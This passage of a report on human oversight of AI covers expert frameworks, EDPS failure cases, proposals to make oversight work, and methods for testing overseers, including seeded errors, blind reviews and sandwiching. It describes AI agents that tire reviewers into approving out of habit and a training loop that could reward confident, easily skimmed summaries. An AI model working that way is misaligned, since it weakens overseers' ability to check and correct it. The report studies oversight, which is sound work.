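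The participants defined oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk. They adopted the four conditions for effectiveness set out by Sterz and colleagues. This is weaker support for the conditions than it seems, because six of the paper's seven authors attended, and four of them sat in the six-person working group that defined oversight.

The legal group concluded that legal criteria alone can't settle how much oversight is enough, because any threshold involves a value judgement. The evaluation group proposed assessing overseers' motivation and their knowledge of the domain, the AI and the oversight task, but the report doesn't specify how to test these. Researchers in the human factors group, who study how people work with machines, called some of the problems "old human factors wine in a new bottle", because pilots and control-room staff have faced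 them for decades.

In March 2026, twenty of the participants published the framework with three layers of oversight. Gaube and colleagues write in it that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood", although they think it is evident that oversight can easily fail. This is compatible with the four conditions, which describe what an overseer must have. They don't specify how many files a recruiter can review before losing concentration, or which course would teach the recruiter to recognise a bad score.

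The framework also describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In the third, called synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone. A recruiter who can take over when the scoring software crashes may still be unable to spot its errors while it is running.

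Neither publication reports how many participants supported each conclusion or who objected. A Delphi study would record this. In such a study, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In a week of group discussion, a few confident speakers can produce an agreement that others only partly share.

### Mistaken assumptions about overseers

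The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that make oversight look safer than it is, and illustrates them with real cases. Several of the assumptions concern overseers' authority, competence and motivation.

Even competent and committed overseers may lack the authority to decide. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, so the grades would have been the same however skilled its members were and however much they cared about the students.

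The EDPS also considers people to lack authority if they could override a system but fear the consequences. Sterz and colleagues would class this reluctance under fitting intentions. Fear and a real lack of authority may both have affected staff in the Polish job centres, where some local managers discouraged overrides and others prohibited them.

Organisations also assume that overseers know what to do. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Reportedly, they often lacked the training to interpret its results, and some followed its recommendations without question.

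Even a trained overseer may not be ready to act. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a lack of ability, but it could equally be a lack of commitment, since the driver chose to watch. US investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to keep her attention on the road.

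The assumption about motivation is that overseers will have fitting intentions. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt searched for people who had been overpaid welfare. Staff were supposed to validate the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. According to the EDPS, the staff had enough power and understanding to intervene. If so, training would not have helped, and management would have had to change the targets.

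The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often each kind occurs.

### Proof before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies also make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable by putting a person nominally in charge, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

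Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency could go ahead.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, is an example of the false reassurance Green describes. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch unsafe recommendations, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge them.

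Screeners at the Allegheny County hotline often went against wrong scores, which is evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. This evidence is compatible with Green's demand for proof, which an agency with screeners like these might be able to meet, but getting the proof in time would be difficult. The Allegheny evidence came from an accidental software fault in a tool already in use. An agency that needed evidence beforehand would have to run a trial, and reviewers who do well in a short trial may be less careful after three years.

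### Distrust built into institutions

Green wants evidence about overseers before anyone relies on them. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes arrangements that limit the damage when overseers fail. Overseers may lack competence or be "harmfully incentivised", and Laux finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on making their work effective. His proposal draws on democratic theory, which holds that citizens can rely on a government without assuming that every official is honest, because courts, elections and public scrutiny restrain the dishonest ones.

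The EDPS summarises his proposal as six principles:

- **Justification:** the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in oversight.
- **Limited institutional competence:** each organisation has a narrow remit ("competence" here means legal powers, not skill).
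- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge the organisation in court.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how its oversight works, including the results of any tests.

Most of these principles protect against self-interest better than against ignorance. The EDPS notes that collective decisions don't guarantee more competence. Five recruiters who don't know that poor audio lowers scores may all confirm the same low score. Rotation can even reduce competence if auditors have to leave just as they learn how a system fails. Sharing the work also means that each overseer might leave a problem to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case.

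### Agents that make oversight harder

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents and the experience of using them make people worse at overseeing them.

Some experts argue that an agent produces plans, actions and text faster than its user can review them, and repeatedly asks for approval. The user, who is also trying to finish a task, begins to approve requests out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and gradually loses the skill needed to judge that work. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the agent, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

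The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts provides some evidence of fatigue, while the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that such people would miss an agent's mistakes. They describe the training loop as a potential problem but don't document a case of it.

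They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that someone using a search engine evaluates a page, whereas someone using an agent has to follow a plan and authorise actions while the agent runs. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. But experienced Claude Code users interrupted their agent more often, which gives the objection some support.

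Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that developers can do this, and that training on users' preferences won't achieve it if tired users prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

Mitchell and colleagues say developers should group related actions for review and let users record their own view before they see the agent's. They say employers should provide breaks, rotate staff, drop targets that discourage scrutiny, and stop people from overseeing outputs they benefit from. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also addresses builders and deployers of agents separately.

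The measures on the list still need testing. For example, recording one's own answer first did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures because they don't expect any single one to be enough.

### Training and better jobs

If people lose skills because an AI does their work, one remedy is to make them do some of it themselves. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. It proposes that organisations require similar practice from staff who work with AI.

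The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures and telling them which errors do the most harm. The harm may range from a bank customer's annoyance at a wrongly blocked payment to a patient's death from a missed cancer. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. This fits the school studies, where practice worked better than reading.

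The EDPS also asks for stable contracts, fair pay and enough time. It gives the example of content moderators, who may have only seconds to judge disturbing material and often get no psychological support. Gaube and colleagues likewise call for investment in training, but say society has to discuss which skills are worth the time and money.

Practice has limits when the AI is better at the task. The World Economic Forum article reports that experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65 per cent of a set of difficult science questions, compared with about 94 per cent for the leading AI model in 2026, and practice is unlikely to close that gap. An overseer may still catch errors by using information the AI lacks, as the hotline screeners did, but the article offers no study showing that regular work without AI helps people do this.

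### If overseers were fully competent or fully committed

Some of the proposals depend more than others on what is wrong with overseers. The table describes what would remain of each proposal if overseers lacked only competence or only commitment.

| Proposal | If overseers were fully competent | If overseers were fully committed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use (Green) | Still needed, because skilled people may not look | Still needed, because willing people may not recognise an error |
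| Built-in distrust (Laux) | Still needed against bad incentives | Rotation matters less; courts still help people harmed by honest mistakes |
| Better-designed agents (Mitchell and colleagues) | Still needed against fatigue and excessive volume | Still needed, because willing people also get tired and lose practice |
| Training | Needed only to keep skills up | Still needed |
| Better jobs | Still needed to give people time and a reason to check | Still needed for time and rest; rewards matter less |

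Whether overseers lack competence or commitment matters most for training and least for Green's proposal, because the evidence he asks for would reveal poor oversight whatever the cause. Even if overseers had both, an agency would still have to justify using the algorithm, since perfect review can't make an illegitimate purpose acceptable.

An employer could adopt all five proposals, but they differ on whether hiring software should run before human oversight of it works. A rule like Green's would keep the software off until the employer had shown that its reviewers catch wrong scores. Training, better jobs and improved screens can all be introduced while the software is running. Until those measures work, applicants are harmed by the errors that reviewers miss, whereas Green's rule would put the burden on the employer, which would have to wait to use the software.

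## Ways to test an overseer

Green's demand for proof before use can be met only if someone can measure how well people oversee an AI system. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can give overseers a system that makes mistakes and count how many they catch. The checklist is quick and cheap, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. The experiment tests the overseers directly, though it takes specialists, time and money, and the result may hold only for the software, task and people tested.

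### What a checklist leaves unproved

Langer and colleagues give three sample items taken directly from Article 14 of the AI Act. The fourth item in the table is a promise that appears in some form in many AI policies, contracts and risk assessments, according to an article on the legal commentary website Mondaq.

| Checklist item | What an employer could show | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
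| The overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much | A signed attendance sheet | That the overseer now trusts it any less |
| The overseer has had adequate training on what the system can and can't do | A course certificate | That the overseer would recognise a score lowered by bad sound |
| The overseer has a stop button | The button | That it works, or that the overseer knows when to press it and would dare to |
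| A person reviews the AI's outputs | A policy and a list of approvals | That anyone opened the files |

The Mondaq article separates a stated control, such as a policy that requires review, from the arrangements that make it work and from the evidence that it did work. For human review, those arrangements include training, time, access to the underlying material and freedom to reject an output without penalty. The ICO's hiring manager, who never read the red applications, could have had all four.

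A longer checklist would help only a little. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could keep adding items forever, such as overseers' skills or maximum shift length, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the audit. They also warn that without concrete standards, an employer can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

They suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. However, nominal oversight can clearly pass a checklist because the certificates and approvals are all in order. An employer might do better to test reviewers wherever a missed error could lose someone their job or harm their health.

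### Comparing results with and without a reviewer

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023) argued in the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right* that the law should require tests of oversight for every high-risk use of AI. In the simplest test, a tester compares the results under human oversight with the results the system would have produced alone.

This comparison depends on how the tester weighs different mistakes. The invented reviewer A made fewer correct decisions than someone who approved everything unread. But if a needless override does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 12, the software's 50 errors do 600 units of harm when nobody intervenes, and A reduces the total to 215. The employer has to choose the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can choose weights that make its reviewers look good.

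The tester should also record the reviewer's final decision, not only whether the reviewer noticed a problem. Walter describes an online experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same.

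Walter's brief proposes that the law limit or prohibit reliance on oversight that fails the test. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials of oversight and proposes instead that a system be kept out of use if it has biases that overseers can't prevent. The second rule protects applicants better, because the first could leave a faulty system running with nobody checking it. The Act as adopted doesn't require randomised trials of oversight.

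### The state of the standards

Much of the detail on how to comply with the AI Act will come from technical standards. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard, on quality management, in July. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has listed it.

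The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft that came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", separate from the one on awareness of automation bias, so the draft goes beyond the first item on the checklist.

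The list also has a clause on reviewers' competence, but it appears under remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). For those systems, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately. No clause heading mentions motivation or willingness to intervene.

*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes a document meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A software company could use the document to test whether its screen leads typical users to accept wrong scores, but it can't test whether a particular customer's recruiters read the files when they are busy.

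ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard with guidance on human oversight, was open for comments until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed it as under development in July. The sheet lists a published European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none on the competence of overseers.

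Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the high-risk duties start on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready. In the meantime, some national authorities have written their own guidance, including Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

### Knowledge examinations

An employer can start testing its overseers before any standard is finished. The cheapest test is an exam. The employer lists the ways its system is known to fail, writes questions that require overseers to apply this knowledge, and updates the questions whenever the software changes. For a hiring system, the employer might describe an applicant with a low score, a strong CV and a crackling recording, and ask what the recruiter should check first.

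An examination tests knowledge but gives almost no evidence of willingness to do the work. Reviewer D, who opened only 160 of 1,000 files, would pass easily. Overseers can game it by memorising answers from colleagues, and employers by setting easy questions. Few employers will feel legal pressure to hold an examination. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* advises companies that the amended literacy duty requires them to document training, not to certify anyone's competence.

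Nuclear power has a much stricter system. In the United States, people who operate a reactor's controls need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get one, they must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes work in a simulator. To keep it, they take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that licensed operators may be unprepared for an emergency. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission found that training hadn't covered serious accidents well enough, and that candidates could fail the sections on emergency procedures and still pass the licensing examination on their average score. An employer testing recruiters who oversee an AI system should therefore set a separate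 pass mark for questions about the system's failures, so that good answers about its menus can't make up for wrong answers to those questions.

It is hard to know how well today's exams for nuclear operators predict performance in an emergency, because serious accidents are so rare that nobody can compare those who scored highly with those who barely passed.

### Simulated cases

In a simulation, reviewers use their normal software and the normal amount of time to work through prepared cases, some with wrong outputs and some with sound ones. The tester counts hits and false alarms and calculates d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias). A good result shows that the reviewer can recognise these errors, which a written examination cannot show. A bad result could come from ignorance or lack of effort, and varying training and incentives separately would help tell them apart.

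The simulation can also test for automation bias if the reviewer judges half of the cases without seeing the AI's output and an equally difficult half with it. If the reviewer gives the right answer alone but the wrong one when the AI suggests it, the AI's output has misled them. This comes close to what the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for in September 2026. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's result has not simply shaped. Crick adds that they also need real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A simulation can include the time limit, but it can't easily show whether a reviewer's boss would let them act on their view.

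Reviewers can game a simulation by concentrating harder than usual or by learning the cases in advance. Airlines have long had the second problem. In the United States and Europe, captains normally return to a simulator about every six months to practise emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. The same few emergencies recur, so pilots know what to expect.

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots faced emergencies first in the familiar form and then without warning in unfamiliar circumstances. They handled the familiar versions well and consistently, but often reacted late or inappropriately when the same problems came as a surprise. The sample was small, but all the pilots were qualified and had practised these emergencies. Similarly, a recruiter who catches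 garbled transcripts in an annual test that always contains them may do much worse on an ordinary day.

### Seeded errors in live work

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message explains that the threat was fictional. A message also appears if the screener misses it. The airport gets a running record of how many fictional threats each screener catches.

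An employer could do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases:

1. Specialists collect real errors of the system and create new ones of the same kinds.
2. The software places them at random among the day's cases, in files that look like any others.
3. The reviewer decides as usual.
4. The software reveals the error immediately and withdraws the case, so that no one acts on it.
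5. The employer adds up the results over weeks or months.

The fourth step needs more care in hiring or medicine than at an airport. A seeded error that slips through could put an invented applicant on a shortlist or a wrong dose in a patient's record.

Seeded errors test knowledge and willingness together, because a reviewer must open the file and recognise the error to catch it. A low catch rate therefore doesn't show which is missing, unless the errors are as obvious as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

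Reviewers can game seeded errors by learning to recognise them, which is easier if the invented applicants all have similar names or the same 30 errors keep coming back. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied whether airports could use fictional threats to assess individual screeners, recommended using a large, representative collection of images and combining results over long periods. A reviewer can also catch more seeds by overriding everything that looks slightly odd. Airport staff can open a bag to see whether an alarm was false, but in hiring, nobody may ever know whether an override of a real case was needless, so the employer also has to mix in cases it knows to be sound.

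There is limited evidence on whether such tests predict how well people detect real threats, because real bombs in baggage are extremely rare. Rarity also makes people miss a larger share of targets. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A test with many seeded errors will therefore tend to overstate the share of rare, natural errors the same person catches.

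US airports were already testing X-ray screeners with fictional images of threats in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because the investigators also tested body searches and other equipment, but good results on the X-ray test didn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint worked.

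### How many errors a test needs

Chance can make a mediocre reviewer look good on a short test. A confidence interval shows how far off a score might be. The Wilson interval suits small samples and scores near 0 or 100 per cent. If a reviewer catches a share p of n errors, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If an employer repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the reviewer's true catch rate. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent of each other and typical of those the employer cares about.

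| Errors caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

With 20 errors, the employer can't confidently say that a reviewer who caught 16 is better than one who caught 12. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 could still miss one error in seven in later work. A test with 100 errors is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one, but not from one who is slightly worse.

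If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer must go through about 10,000 cases to encounter 100 natural errors. At 100 cases a day, that takes 100 working days, and independent experts would have to check all 10,000 cases to find the errors. Seeding errors avoids that checking, because the employer already knows where they are.

Seeding errors quickly, however, can make oversight look better than it is. Suppose the employer places 100 errors among 2,000 real cases, so that the test takes about a month. The real cases already contain about 20 natural errors, so the total error rate rises to 5.7 per cent. In the simple effort model, a self-interested reviewer checks only if the rate is above 3.75 per cent. This reviewer would normally check nothing, but during the test would check every file and catch 80 per cent of the errors. The employer would wrongly conclude that its usual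 oversight was fairly good. Spreading the same seeds over 10,000 cases keeps the rate near 2 per cent and gives a more accurate result, but the test then takes about half a year, and the software may change in that time.

An employer with ten reviewers can give each of them ten seeded errors and quickly learn how the team performs as a whole, but it would learn very little about any one member.

### Blind second reviews and logs

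Seeded errors include only mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, an employer can have independent experts recheck a random sample of approved cases, as with the Polish job centres. The second review should be blind, meaning that the experts see neither the first reviewer's decision nor the AI's output. Otherwise they may defer to a colleague or make the same mistake as the software. A third expert can settle disagreements.

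A blind second review measures ordinary work better than any announced test because the first reviewer doesn't know which cases the experts will examine. It catches failures of both knowledge and willingness. If the experts find 5 errors in 500 approved cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, so 10,000 approvals could include about 40 to 230 errors. An employer that needs a more exact figure has to pay for more second reviews, so the method suits a yearly audit better than a weekly check.

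A random sample is hard for reviewers to game, but their employer can still do so by choosing experts from the reviewers' own team, letting them see the original decisions, or leaving out difficult cases. Experts also disagree about borderline applicants, so a reviewer shouldn't lose marks for a defensible choice.

Logs take the least effort to collect because the software already keeps them. They are better evidence of willingness than of knowledge, and they are the easiest evidence to fake once people know they are being watched. A recruiter can open every file and wait 40 seconds without reading it, or override a few harmless recommendations to make their override rate look normal. Employers should therefore use logs to decide where to look more closely, not to rank their staff.

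### Testing commitment

All of these methods measure competence better than commitment, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared supermarket cashiers' results in a short announced test with computer records of their ordinary work. The two were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on a normal day. Reviewing is likely to show the same gap, since nobody watches the recruiter on a normal day either.

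Seeded errors narrow the gap, but a reviewer who knows that some errors are planted has a reason to look for them other than concern for the applicants. This may not matter if the employer seeds errors permanently, because the reviewer will keep looking and catch natural errors too. Airports use fictional threats partly for this reason. But the test then shows that the reviewer responds to tests, and the reviewer may stop making the effort if the employer stops seeding errors.

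A larger problem is that the employer wants reviewers to catch the errors it plants. A recruiter who catches one gets a friendly message, while a recruiter who blocks the chief executive's favourite candidate might lose a promotion. An employer could test reviewers under that kind of pressure by having a manager push them to approve a faulty recommendation. But it would have to deceive its staff, and could do so only a few times before they began to treat real pressure as a test.

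Expert overseers can still fail to act on a danger. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio might have dangerous cracks and considered ordering it to shut down by the end of the year. They let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. These overseers were specialists with the legal power to act, and a harder test of their expertise would not have reduced that cost.

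An outsider has to rely mostly on indirect evidence of commitment, such as how an organisation treats dissent. US rules forbid nuclear companies to punish employees who raise safety concerns, and pilots who report their own unintended violations to a confidential NASA programme can often avoid a penalty. If a company that uses AI promises in writing not to punish dissent, that promise is weak evidence on its own. An auditor can ask for the names of people who overrode the system against a manager's wishes, and check their later appraisals and promotions. However, the list will omit anyone who was too afraid of retaliation to object.

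Past interventions that cost the organisation money or delayed its work are stronger evidence, because they are hard to fake. The auditor could ask a recruiter about the last override that delayed a hire, or a board about the last system it withdrew while it was still making money. However, a committee that has never stopped anything may never have had reason to, and a company can publicise one halt that did it little harm while not mentioning the more damaging halts it avoided. This selective publicity also makes OpenAI's halts in 2026 hard to judge.

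Pay is easier to check. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. An auditor can read the bonus formula to see whether an overridden case counts towards the daily target, and compare the time needed for careful review with the time available. Reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on how many cases they finish have one less reason to approve blindly, though they may still not care about the applicants, and their employer could still pressure them informally. But if the formula rewards speed alone, as the targets did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, an auditor has good reason to doubt the review without testing anyone.

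### Cases without a known answer

Like d′, these tests require knowing which outputs were wrong, and in hiring people often don't know that or can't agree on what counts as fair. A tester can sometimes avoid this problem by checking for consistency. The tester gives the same reviewer two versions of an application, weeks apart, that differ only in the applicant's nationality. If the reviewer corrects a low score for one version and accepts it for the other, something is wrong, even if nobody knows how well the applicant would have done the job. This method can detect unequal treatment of similar people, but not a standard that is unfair to everyone in the same way.

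A tester can also create an error from a case with a known answer, for instance by adding noise to a clear recording until the software transcribes it incorrectly. The reviewer then has to notice that the software's score is based on a bad transcript, which doesn't require predicting anyone's career. Testers can only create the kinds of errors they know about, so a reviewer who catches them all may still miss a new kind.

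Testing becomes harder still when the AI knows more than the people who write the test. They can plant crude mistakes, but a system that outperforms them will mostly make mistakes they wouldn't recognise. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses an arrangement called sandwiching, in which the overseers know less about the subject than the AI, and experts who know more than the AI check the result. A hospital could give junior doctors a system that outperforms them, then have leading specialists count how many of its errors the junior doctors caught. If nobody knows more than the AI, testers have to use tasks whose answers they can check later, such as forecasts or designs that can be tested under load, and hope that a reviewer who does well on those also does well on questions that nobody can check.
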